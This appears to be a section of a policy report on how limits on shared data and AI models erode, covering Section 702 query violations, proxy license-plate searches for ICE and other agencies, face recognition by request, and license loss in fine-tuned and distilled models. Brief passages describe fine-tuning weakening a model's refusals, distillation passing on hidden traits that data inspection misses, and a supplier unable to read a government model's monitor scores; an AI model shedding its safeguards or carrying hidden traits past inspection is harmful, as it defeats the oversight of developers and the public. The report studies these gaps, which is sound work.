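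The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the program every year. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes the three sets of rules the government must submit. Targeting rules cover whose messages it may collect, minimization rules limit the collection and handling of Americans' information, and querying rules govern searches of what it has collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) shows that agencies have their own versions of these rules. Court-approved FBI rules therefore apply directly to raw messages that reach the FBI, so the limits do not depend on a promise from the FBI to the NSA.

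The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets. No agency may search another's holdings. An officer who searches the raw messages must be looking for foreign intelligence and have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some.

In January 2017 the government published procedures for a different set of raw intercepts, which the NSA collects under an executive order. The procedures let other intelligence agencies receive this material if those agencies protect Americans' information much as the NSA must. These rules also continue to apply after the data is shared, but the surveillance court does not supervise them.

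The Section 702 rules extend to some derived products. In its intelligence reports, the NSA generally replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and a reader who needs the name must ask for it. ODNI counted 2,000 reports in 2025 that openly identified at least one American, up from 1,243 in 2023. Those figures include reports that combine Section 702 material with other sources. In such reports, the NSA cannot readily tell which source an American's identity came from, even though the system is closely supervised.

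### Violations, reforms and the filter tools

For years the FBI searched the messages far more freely than its rules allowed. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that the court rebuked the FBI for tens of thousands of improper searches. These included more than 70,000 in March 2017, connected with security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings. In a 2022 opinion published in 2023, the court described a search covering more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the standard.

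The FBI began tightening its procedures, and in April 2024 Congress added more requirements. FBI staff must now opt in to include Section 702 data in a search. Before searching for an American, they must write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department audits every such search within 180 days. Congress also banned most FBI searches that look only for evidence of crime.

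ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* shows that the FBI's queries about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. More than half of the drop from 2022 to 2024 came before Congress passed the new law, so the law cannot explain all of it. The figures count each distinct search term once, even if an officer uses it many times.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report the board has not voted on, found that 98.5% of the FBI's queries about Americans complied with the rules in the months after the law passed. The staff thought the reforms were working, but warned that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment might be deterring useful searches. Queries about sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups,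 rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

The official counts may also be too low. On March 17, 2026, the court issued a classified opinion about tools that filter Section 702 data. According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), the court found that agencies had avoided oversight by using these tools to narrow results without searching for a particular person. For example, an analyst could open all of a foreign target's messages and then filter them by an American correspondent. This would show much the same messages as a search for the American, but the system might not record a query.

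The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, cites press reports that the FBI adopted a second filter after the Justice Department shut down the first in 2024, and that the NSA and CIA used similar tools. It concludes that all three agencies' query counts for 2025 are incomplete. If so, the fall in the FBI's numbers partly reflects a change in how its staff searched. Without the opinion, nobody outside the government can tell how much of the fall that change explains.

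The American Prospect (2026) reported that the court ordered the agencies to re-engineer the filters. Senator Ron Wyden cited press reports that the administration was appealing instead (Congressional Record, April 16, 2026). The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to review significant opinions for release, and for this opinion that period ended in mid-September. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government had missed the deadline. The opinion was still secret in late October, when Laperruque (2026) accused the government of breaking the law in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

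Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that collection continues under existing court orders until they expire. The court keeps its authority over those orders, and companies must still comply with them. The orders expire on March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target. In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress takes over in January, possibly through the annual defense bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Wyden and other critics want major reforms first and have long sought a warrant requirement.

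### What an AI supplier or a city lacks

Intelligence services respect caveats that have no legal force mainly because they expect to need each other again. In a simple model, let g be what a recipient would gain from breaching a caveat, d the chance that the originator finds out, and L the value of the future information the recipient would then lose. A recipient that cares only about its own interests will respect the caveat if d × L is greater than g. This means d must exceed 1% if L is a hundred times g, and 50% if L is only twice g.

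Close allies would lose a lot if an originator stopped sharing intelligence with them. When a city shares license-plate records with hundreds of police departments, each department has much less to lose, because it would still have everyone else's data if the city cut it off. The city would also struggle to work out which department had passed a record on. It could gain leverage by sharing with fewer departments and making renewal depend on their conduct.

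An AI supplier deals repeatedly with its government customers, but with little reciprocity. Anthropic provided a model and the Pentagon paid for it, but the Pentagon could get models elsewhere. When the two disagreed over Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon cut off the relationship.

Markings would be easier to adopt. A city could attach a caveat to every record it exports, stating who may use it, for what, and whom to call, as O'Connor recommended. Government agencies could label text that a restricted model helped write and carry the label into later documents, using the practices and software they already have for classified material. But a supplier alone cannot impose that duty on an agency's staff, and a label has little effect if deleting it has no consequences.

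The largest gap is in the power to inspect. The Justice Department can examine the FBI's search records, and the surveillance court can withhold approval. ODNI reports that FBI staff involved in a violation immediately lose access to the raw data while the violation is reviewed. By contrast, Anthropic cannot even read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records. A city can cut off a department's access to its database, but it normally has no right to search that department's files for copies. Even the surveillance court, which has far greater powers, was still finding unrecorded ways of searching in 2026.

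## Searches run on another agency's behalf

Most police databases control access by account. A proxy search is one that an authorized user runs for someone without access. For example, an immigration agent without a login could phone a county deputy, who would type in a license plate and read out where the car had been. The database would record an ordinary search by the county.

An access rule limits who may run a query, but not who may request it or learn the result. To stop the deputy's search, the city that owns the records would also need a rule limiting the purposes of searches or the sharing of results, and some way to find out that the agent had called. The deputy may be following his own county's rules, which might even encourage him to help.

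Immigration agents have asked local police to search license-plate data for them for years. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) recalls that in 2019 ICE was getting data from a plate-reader system run by Motorola, partly by asking friendly local officers to search it. Motorola's competitor Flock has no contract with ICE, but in May 2025 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* described more than 4,000 searches of Flock's network by state and local police that were for federal agencies or had a possible immigration focus. The searches appeared in the logs of one police department, in Danville, Illinois. Because the count includes searches with only a possible immigration focus, it is an uncertain measure of what ICE asked for.

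### Fusion centers

Fusion centers are state or regional offices that pool and analyze information from local, state and federal agencies and answer other agencies' questions. States began opening them after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Mission Local (2026) reports that there are now 80. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to support the centers with staff, training and advice, but state and local governments still run them, often with federal grants and with federal officers in the building. A center in California is therefore a California agency under California law, even though it does much of its work for people who are not subject to that law.

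The case for pooling is strongest for crimes that cross jurisdictions. When one crew robs shops in five counties, the robberies may look unrelated to the local police departments, and a small department may have no analyst to connect them. A shared office can also warn two teams that they are about to raid the same house.

The main official criticism came from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in October 2012, after a two-year inquiry. Its staff examined 610 draft intelligence reports that Homeland Security officers at the centers had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The department had canceled 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or risked violating people's privacy. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist plot. The department could only estimate what it had spent on the centers, and its figures ranged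 from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

Homeland Security called the findings outdated and said they overlooked what the centers gained from federal help. The inquiry concentrated on terrorism reports sent to Washington, so it provides little evidence of the centers' value in solving robberies. Its evidence shows that a reviewer often stopped a bad report before anyone else received it. Normally, no one reviews the result of a license-plate database search this way, because it comes back within seconds.

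### How San Francisco's plate data left California

California's 2015 law on license-plate readers lets a public agency share plate data only with another public agency. The law defines public agencies as state and local bodies in California, so federal agencies and police in other states may not receive the data.

San Francisco's police began using Flock cameras in 2024. The cameras photograph each passing car, and software turns the pictures into records that officers can search by plate, model or color. Each department controls its own camera network and chooses which other agencies may search its records. San Francisco shared its data with 319 California agencies, according to *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026).

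One of them was a fusion center, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), and state law allowed this. NCRIC then let analysts from the Western States Information Network (WSIN) use its access to run searches at night. WSIN is a federally funded group in Sacramento that supports investigators across the western states. Its analysts ran searches for about three dozen federal and out-of-state agencies.

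According to minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026), Chief Derrick Lew relayed WSIN's explanation that the analysts did not know California law prohibited this. NCRIC had in effect hired a subcontractor without a flow-down clause, because it passed on the ability to search but apparently not the condition on which San Francisco had granted it.

KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that a routine audit in May 2026 found 299 improper queries over about a year, or 0.005% of all queries in that period. That percentage implies about six million queries in total, or more than 16,000 a day. Each improper query also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies simultaneously, for a total of roughly 160,000 to 230,000 searches of their data. Those agencies' logs should have contained the same entries, but San Francisco says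 it was the only agency to notice them.

The requesters included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the IRS, the US Marshals, the Forest Service and the Idaho and Oregon state police. Mission Local saw a list of the reasons for their searches, which ranged from homicide, kidnapping and child sexual assault to theft and poaching. The police found no query that mentioned immigration or reproductive rights, and did not identify ICE or Homeland Security as a requester. But a requester could have passed a result to ICE later, and the IRS had already given ICE tens of thousands of taxpayers' addresses.

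San Francisco's log shows that someone searched for a plate, but not whether the cameras had seen it. "We don't know what was actually disseminated," Lew said, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*. The city therefore cannot tell a federal agency which records to delete, and it took the only step it could, which was to cut off access for NCRIC and WSIN.

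The auditors found these 299 searches because the log entries named outside agencies. Analysts who knew they were breaking the law might have left the names out. If analysts named the requesting agency in half of the improper searches, the true total would be about 600, and if they named it in one in ten, about 3,000. No one has published an estimate of that proportion, so 299 is best read as a minimum.

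The police also say that no federal or out-of-state agency ever had direct access to their system. Brian Hofer, who runs the civil rights group Secure Justice, disputes this and told Zhou that 3,841 agencies outside California made more than 1.7 million queries in 2024 and 2025. Both statements can be true only if "direct access" excludes Flock's national lookup, which lets a department search the cameras of every other participating department in the country. Flock Safety (2026) acknowledged in a letter to California agencies that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities, which is consistent with Hofer's account. The company disabled the national lookup for California in March 2025. If Hofer's figure is roughly right, that change removed far more outside searches than the known proxy searches later replaced.

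### Front, back and side doors in Washington State

The most detailed study of these routes is the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). In July 2025, its researchers filed public records requests with 48 Washington law enforcement agencies that used Flock. They asked for each agency's sharing settings, its log of searches by its own staff and its log of searches by outsiders. By October they had received records from 35 jurisdictions, though they say their findings are based on 31. They sorted these findings into three "doors".

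| Route | How the federal agency gets the data | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | A local agency shares its cameras directly with Border Patrol | At least 8 agencies |
| Back door | Border Patrol searches the cameras of an agency that has not explicitly authorized it | At least 10 police departments |
| Side door | An officer with access searches for a federal agency that has none | One clear case by a Washington agency for ICE, and thousands of immigration-related searches by police elsewhere |

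Flock's trial project with Customs and Border Protection, Border Patrol's parent agency, probably explains the back door. Border Patrol's searches ran from at least May 9 to August 24, 2025, exactly the dates Flock later published for the trial. Flock conceded in August 2025 that it had "communicated poorly" about federal access. The researchers could not rule out that some departments had instead opened their cameras by ticking the box for the national lookup.

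The clear case of searching on another agency's behalf took place on May 23, 2025, when someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches and gave "ICE" as the reason. The searches covered 89 networks and appeared in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies. State law restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement, and the researchers thought the searches almost certainly broke it.

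Other cases were less certain. Police in Kent gave "HSI assist" as a reason, but Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of ICE, also investigates drug and human trafficking, although the government had reportedly moved about 90% of HSI's investigators to deportation work. The study also cites a local blog's report that in June 2025, HSI agents and others emailed police mailing lists to ask for Flock searches, and that officers from several departments in western Washington ran them.

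Sharing settings did not reliably show who was searching. Renton's police had a list of 91 networks that other organizations shared with them, but their log showed searches of as many as 6,511 networks. Renton's list of partners contained no federal agency, yet Border Patrol had searched its cameras.

The study names three agencies with no documented exposure through the back or side door (Olympia, Mount Vernon and Kittitas County) and suggests they were safer because they shared only within the state. But its own records list out-of-state partners for Kittitas County in an appendix and show that one of Kent's "HSI assist" searches reached Mount Vernon's cameras. Sharing only with Washington agencies probably kept Border Patrol out, but it could not stop a Washington officer from running a search for another agency.

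The counts have other limits. Five cities refused to release their logs of outside searches, arguing that logs nobody had reviewed were not public records. The logs the researchers obtained list searches but not their results, and the purpose recorded for each search is whatever the user typed. The day after the study was published, Flock Safety alleged many "mischaracterizations and factual errors" in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) and complained that the researchers had never contacted the company. But Flock's published trial dates support one of the study's most serious findings.

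### When the searching officer answers to another state's law

Virginia's police departments said they would not use their cameras for immigration enforcement. Over 12 months, outside agencies ran nearly 3,000 searches of Virginia cameras with terms such as "ICE" and "deportee", according to a Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism report summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. That count comes from the logs of only two places, Bridgewater and Mecklenburg County. In Richmond, an analyst from the federal firearms bureau used the city's plate system to help with an immigration investigation after people escaped from an ICE detention center. The analyst had access to the system, so the fault was the purpose of the search. The police then blocked federal access.

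Idaho law limits license plate searches to crimes, traffic accidents and missing or endangered people, and Twin Falls police also prohibit immigration searches. Outside agencies still searched the city's cameras for immigration purposes at least 631 times in March, May and June 2026, according to *Immigration searches were conducted on Twin Falls Flock network* (Termite, 2026), which draws on records that activists obtained. The Indiana State Police gave "Immigration (civil/administrative)" as the reason for one search.

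Lieutenant Steven Gassert of the Twin Falls police said none of these searches returned data from the city's cameras, though any match would have been shared automatically. He said his department turned down requests for access from the FBI and immigration authorities every week. But he also argued that officers in other states have to follow only their own state's law. If he is right, the searches eroded Idaho's limit without violating it, because the people searching were not subject to it. Idaho's attorney general's office could not be reached about whether such searches are punishable.

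Twin Falls had accepted this risk in exchange for access to the national network, which a department can search only if it opens its own cameras to everyone else on it. Police value that access because suspects drive from one town to another. The city left the national lookup on July 22, two days after a reporter asked about the immigration searches, although Gassert said the decision was not about those searches in particular.

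Nearly 800 officers of Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission have joined 287(g), a federal program that gives state and local police some powers of immigration officers. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes 38 immigration searches by these officers in January 2026, each covering more than 5,000 networks. The records came from Ball State University in Indiana, whose campus cameras were among those searched. A ban on federal users does not exclude these officers, because they have state accounts. By the formula for partner pools, some member of a pool of 5,000 networks is almost certain to work for ICE.

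*Flock Favors*, a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and the civil rights group LatinoJustice, documents searches that police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga explicitly ran for ICE. It also describes patterns at the State Police and the New York State Intelligence Center, the state's fusion center, that suggest officers used generic labels to hide more immigration searches. Both groups campaign against this kind of surveillance, and the finding about hidden searches is an inference. Officers may enter a vague reason to conceal a search for ICE or simply because they are in a hurry.

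### ICE's entries in the national hotlist

Plate readers can also work without anyone typing a query. They compare each passing car's plate with hotlists of plates that police want to find, and alert an officer to a match. Many departments use hotlists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which has separate lists for stolen vehicles, missing persons and other topics.

One of the alert topics a department can select in Flock's settings is "Immigration Violator". In June 2026 the digital rights group EFF reported that only ICE may add records to this topic. Some of those records are based on administrative warrants, which ICE's own agents issue without a judge. A department that selects the topic gets an alert whenever its cameras detect a plate in those records. Flock says that ICE does not receive the alert, but the department may call ICE or have its own officers stop the car.

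Under this arrangement, ICE chooses the plates and local cameras scan for them all day on its behalf. Police in Sparks, Nevada, told the public that they prohibited using their plate readers for immigration enforcement, but records showed that they subscribed to ICE's list. Only 13 agencies had answered EFF's requests by then, and some of those had the list switched off, so nobody knows how common such subscriptions are. The problem is one of the easiest to fix, since an administrator only has to untick a box.

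### Face recognition by request

In the plate-reader cases, outsiders get around restrictions set by the data's owner. Police have sometimes had someone else run face recognition searches for them to get around restrictions on their own use.

San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Austin adopted a ban in 2020. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in both cities had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches. San Francisco police made at least five requests, none of which produced a match. A San Francisco police spokesman said that the requests had violated the city's ordinance and that the department had not authorized them.

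San Francisco's ordinance covers information obtained from face recognition as well as the software itself, so the requests breached it. A ban on the software alone would have left officers free to ask a neighboring agency to run the search. But even the broader ordinance is hard to apply when another agency runs a search without being asked. In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that NCRIC, the fusion center in the license-plate case, had run a suspect's photo through face recognition after the city's police circulated the photo in a bulletin. The police said they had not asked for the search.

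An agency other than a police force can also run the search. New York's police generally limited their face searches to arrest and parole photos. In July 2025 the news site The City reported that a fire marshal had run a protester's picture through Clearview AI to help a police detective identify him. Clearview compares faces with billions of photos taken from the web, and the fire department had the software for its own investigations. A judge dismissed the criminal case that followed. The police policy did not apply to fire marshals, so a citywide rule would have been harder to avoid.

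### Filters, menus and sharing settings

Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) gives dates for the many controls the company has added since the first reports. In June 2025 the company began blocking searches whose stated reason included immigration or reproductive health terms, first in Illinois and Colorado and then in other states with relevant laws. Since November 2025 agencies anywhere have been able to turn these filters on. In December 2025 Flock began requiring users to choose an offense type from a menu based on the FBI's crime categories before every search.

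These controls depend on officers answering honestly. In *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026), the ACLU says that officers got past the keyword filter by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe", and argues that the menu just gives them a list of acceptable answers. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ACLU senior policy counselor Chad Marlow was still making this case in late November.

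The criticism is largely right, but a filter can still be useful. It would have stopped the Yakima County search, in which the user openly wrote "ICE". An officer whose search is blocked also learns that the state forbids it and can no longer claim ignorance. If the officer then enters a false reason, that is evidence of intent. In the San Francisco case, however, WSIN's analysts were investigating homicides and drug trafficking, which no filter would block. California objected to who was asking, and neither the filter nor the menu deals with that.

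In August 2026 Flock's chief executive announced a way to filter shared access by offense in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). One city could let another search its cameras for stolen cars and violent crime but not for immigration. This would suit a city such as Twin Falls, which wants to catch traveling suspects without helping ICE, but the filter again relies on the offense the searcher selects.

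Settings that block sharing are more reliable because they do not depend on anyone's stated purpose. Since August 2025 federal agencies have had no access to Flock's statewide and national lookups, and can search a department's cameras only if that department shares with them individually. Agencies in California can no longer share with out-of-state or federal agencies at all. A user with access can still run searches for an agency without it, so an originator has to consider how many agencies it lets in. San Francisco could reduce its exposure by sharing with the thirty agencies it works with most instead of 319, though this would make some investigations elsewhere in the state harder.

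Deleting data early limits every search, whatever reason the user gives. Flock has cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, although existing customers keep the period they already had. Langley says that more than 90% of searches without a full plate number take place within a week, so police would lose fairly little. The ACLU worries about a new "Evidence Mode" that preserves data for active cases, because Flock has not made clear whether it will keep only relevant matches or everything a search covers. Early deletion does not limit hotlist alerts, which police receive as the car drives past.

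### What the logs can show

Flock responded to the San Francisco audit by saying that its system had not malfunctioned and that no one had gained unauthorized access. The company said authorized users had run searches that turned out to be inconsistent with California's rules, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (2026). Flock spokesman Paris Lewbel told KTVU that the audit logs were "exactly what enabled SFPD to identify the issue and respond".

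That is true of San Francisco, which would not have found the searches without the logs, and most of the evidence about Flock in other states comes from logs too. But the searches had been going on for about a year when the city found them, and hundreds of other agencies had the same entries and apparently missed them. The main objection is that the only reason a log records for a search is the one the user types, so the log can prove that a search took place but not why or for whom.

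Someone also has to read the right logs. Police in Redwood City, California, said in May 2026 that they had seen no evidence of unauthorized access, but they had been checking their own settings. The Almanac reports that their representative later called this the "wrong approach". A proper review meant going through roughly 10 million records with a purpose-built tool. The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, argues that audits cannot be effective when too few staff are responsible for them.

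Outsiders have done much of this checking, but it is becoming more difficult for them. In December 2025, Flock began masking sensitive fields in departments' logs of outside searches. The company says this protects officers and active investigations from exposure through records requests, but it also makes it harder for journalists and neighboring cities to recognize a proxy search. 404 Media reports that authorities have advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searches.

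Flock says that by the end of 2026 it will require a case code for every police search, except in emergencies, and make all police customers use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags abnormal activity. Langley links the tool to the arrests of several officers for alleged misuse. The ACLU replies that nobody outside the company has tested it, so the officers arrested could be 95% of offenders or 5%. Even a good tool of this kind may be poorly suited to catching proxy searches, because a deputy's single plate search for a federal colleague looks routine, unlike an officer's nightly searches for a former partner's car.

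Case codes are more promising if auditors use them. Each month, auditors could open the case files for a random sample of searches and check whether the department had a case of its own. A required "requested by" field would also help. Officers could lie in it, but WSIN's analysts did not know they were doing anything wrong and would presumably have filled it in truthfully. The software could then have blocked those searches before they ran.

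### The 2026 laws in Washington and New York

Washington had no law on plate readers when the university study appeared. It passed one within five months, partly in response to the study, according to *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (Goldstein-Street, 2026). *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) took effect on March 30. It prohibits state and local agencies from using plate readers for immigration enforcement and allows direct access only to other authorized state and local agencies. It deals with proxy searches better than an access rule alone would, because it also bars agencies from disclosing plate data except as a judicial proceeding requires. A deputy with a valid reason to run a search would therefore still break the law by reading the result to a federal agent.

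The disclosure ban, read literally, would stop the deputy from telling the FBI where a kidnapper's car was unless a court became involved. Some officers will probably ignore the ban in that case, and few people would want to punish them.

The law also requires software vendors to turn sharing off by default and to provide technical controls against unauthorized sharing and "secondary transfer". Vendors may not change sharing permissions without the agency's knowledge or consent. These rules would have prevented the back-door searches of 2025, but software cannot prevent an officer from running a search that another agency requests by phone.

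Agencies must keep a record of every search for two years, including the user, the user's organization, the specific purpose and the case number, and must audit these records at least once a year. The required details do not include the person who requested the search, a surprising gap given how clearly the study had described side-door searches. The audit requirement does make it hard for a city to keep arguing that its logs are not public records because nobody has looked at them. The Association of Washington Cities (2026) notes that the law's exemption from public disclosure covers plate data but not audit trails.

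A willful violation is a crime, so analysts who did not know the law, like those at WSIN, might escape the criminal penalty. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, but a driver would first have to discover the search, and the law requires agencies to partly redact plate numbers in the logs they release. The ACLU's Washington chapter, which had led the campaign for a law, was disappointed with the result. Legislators had lengthened the bill's retention limit from 72 hours to 21 days and expanded the permitted uses from felonies to include gross misdemeanors.

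New York's legislature regulated cooperation with ICE instead of plate data. The New York State Senate's *Local cops, local crimes act* (2026) bans 287(g) agreements, including any "formal or informal agreement" under which an officer may assist immigration enforcement. It voided existing agreements on August 25. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project reads the act as banning informal cooperation. But *Albany Reins in Police Collaboration With ICE but Doesn’t Ban Informal Cooperation* (Taft, 2026) reports that legislators removed most limits on informal collaboration during negotiations, after Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the limits could obstruct criminal investigations.

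Taft's account fits the rest of the package better. A new rule stops state and municipal employees from giving personal information to immigration authorities, but it exempts police. According to the New York State Association of Chiefs of Police's *Budget Legislation Affecting Interactions with Immigration Enforcement* (2026), it also exempts civilian staff whose duties include collecting, analyzing or sharing intelligence. Fusion center analysts fit that description. A standing promise to run license plates for ICE might count as an informal agreement under the act, but a single search done as a favor probably would not.

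The state attorney general's new Office of Immigrant Trust will have to decide where that line falls. It can investigate complaints, issue subpoenas and sue agencies, so unlike a neighboring city, it has the power to inspect a police department's files. With a subpoena, it could compare a search labeled "investigation" with the emails and calls the officer received that day. However, New York does not require police to document their plate searches, and the office would usually need a complaint or a suspicious entry to know where to look.

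## Fine-tuned, distilled and relicensed models

A developer that has published a model cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a request, and can use them to make a new model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with ties to China's military had built a military question-answering tool on an early version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company called the use unauthorized, but it could do little about the copy the researchers already had.

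A derived model can inherit legal limits through a license or contract and behavioral limits through the refusals its parent model learned, but it often inherits only one of the two.

### Four ways to derive a model

| Method | What the maker uses | What can pass on legally | What can pass on in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A parent's weights and new training data | The parent's license, if it covers derivatives and a court would enforce it | Most abilities, and some or all refusals |
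| Merging | The weights of two or more models | Every parent's license, even if they conflict | A mixture that is hard to predict |
| Distillation | A parent's answers | A promise made by whoever collected the answers | Skills and habits that the answers display |
| Training on restricted data | Someone else's dataset | The data's license or legal limits, unless training needs no permission | Patterns in the data, and occasionally whole records |

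Among derived models, fine-tuned ones are the most likely to remain covered by the parent model's license, because they contain the parent's weights in slightly altered form. But fine-tuning can weaken the refusals a model has learned, sometimes unintentionally. A fine-tuned model may therefore help with surveillance even though its license forbids it.

Developers merge models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. This works best when the models derive from the same base model, so their licenses often match. If one model's license allows commercial use and another's forbids it, it is safer to follow the stricter license.

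Distillation uses none of the parent model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) lists terms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others that forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competing models. These terms protect the seller's market but don't extend the seller's ban on surveillance to the new model, so a customer who breaks them may end up with a capable model that has no use policy.

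A model can also be derived from two others. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made several smaller models by training existing ones, including versions of Llama, on answers from its R1 model. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, these smaller models are subject to both the permissive MIT license and the license of the model DeepSeek started from. Meta's use policy therefore still applies to the Llama-based models, though someone who notices only the MIT label could easily miss it.

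A model trained on another model's answers picks up whatever habits those answers display, including refusals if its developer leaves them in. It can also pick up traits that nobody would spot in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but the effect depended on both models having the same or a very similar starting point. Inspecting the training data may therefore not reveal everything the new model has inherited.

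A company may not need the owner's permission to train on restricted data, because fair use of copyrighted work requires no license. US courts have disagreed about when training qualifies as fair use. *Shadow Derivatives* recounts that a California judge called Anthropic's training "exceedingly transformative", but in September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defense for a legal search tool that competed with its source. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) notes that contract claims may survive even where training is fair use. A company that accepted terms against AI training could therefore still be in breach, but someone who later downloads its model has not agreed to those terms.

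### Licenses that require their own copying

Some developers use behavioral-use licenses, which allow most uses, forbid a list of harmful ones and require anyone who passes the model on to include the list. The best known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) places Meta's Llama license in the same family. It reports licenses of this kind on 12.1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and open-source licenses on 61.5%.

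They also run an online tool that assembles a RAIL license from 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. In 14 months people made just over 300 licenses with it. The clauses on warfare, injury and death were among the least popular, probably because most users could not imagine a text generator causing such harm. A developer who leaves those clauses out may have few grounds to object if a military customer uses the model.

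Google's Gemma license requires anyone who distributes Gemma or a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. This rule, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), is typical, and Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* includes the same requirement. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* also requires distributors to include a notice file and comply with Meta's acceptable use policy. If someone uses Llama to build another model and distributes it, the new model's name must begin with "Llama".

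Meta's rule that derived models carry the Llama name is a good idea, because it lets people see what a model was built from without reading the license. The rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. The Llama 2 license banned using those outputs to improve other language models, but Meta lifted the ban with Llama 3.1 and required the name instead. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the naming rule.

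A copying rule works much like a flow-down clause, but without a sale or negotiation. It is just as fragile, because if one person omits the terms, everyone after them gets no notice. Often there are no terms to copy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 refer to a use policy, while 61.4% have permissive licenses. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither their licenses nor their model cards (the descriptions that accompany models) mention it, so a developer could use Qwen without learning that the policy exists.

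### How often the terms disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how well restrictions survive when programmers build models into software. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face up to April 2025, and searched for 9,112 of the more popular models on GitHub, where programmers publish code. They analyzed the structure of each program to check that it loaded the model and didn't just name it in a comment, which left 6,999 models and 136,375 software projects. A scanner identified the licenses in each project, and a rule engine compared them with the model's license.

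Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted with the model's license, nearly always because a permissive license had replaced a restrictive one. The conflict rate between datasets and models was 17.5%. When the model had a machine-learning license, the category that includes RAIL and Llama, only 0.4% of projects kept a license of that kind. *Don't Trust the Label*, the team's study of complete chains, found that share to be 4.2% in a different sample.

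The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how one interprets machine-learning licenses. Projects that replaced a machine-learning license with a permissive one account for 84.9% of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Under a European Commission compatibility table designed for ordinary software, only 3.2% of the links conflict. Jewitt and colleagues consider that figure far too low, because the table ignores use limits and because machine-learning licenses commonly require applications to include the original terms.

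The audit's own figure may be too high, though. A program that loads Llama by name usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, rather than including them. A programmer who puts an MIT license on such a program is licensing their own code, and arguably hasn't distributed Llama. The audit is better evidence that users aren't warned about the model's restrictions than that programmers are infringing its license, since someone who reads only the project's license won't learn about those restrictions.

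Many of the conflicts look like carelessness. For 86.4% of those between models and projects, the rule engine found another license that would have satisfied the model's terms. But choosing a different license would not solve the problem for a company that builds a commercial product on a model trained on data restricted to non-commercial use.

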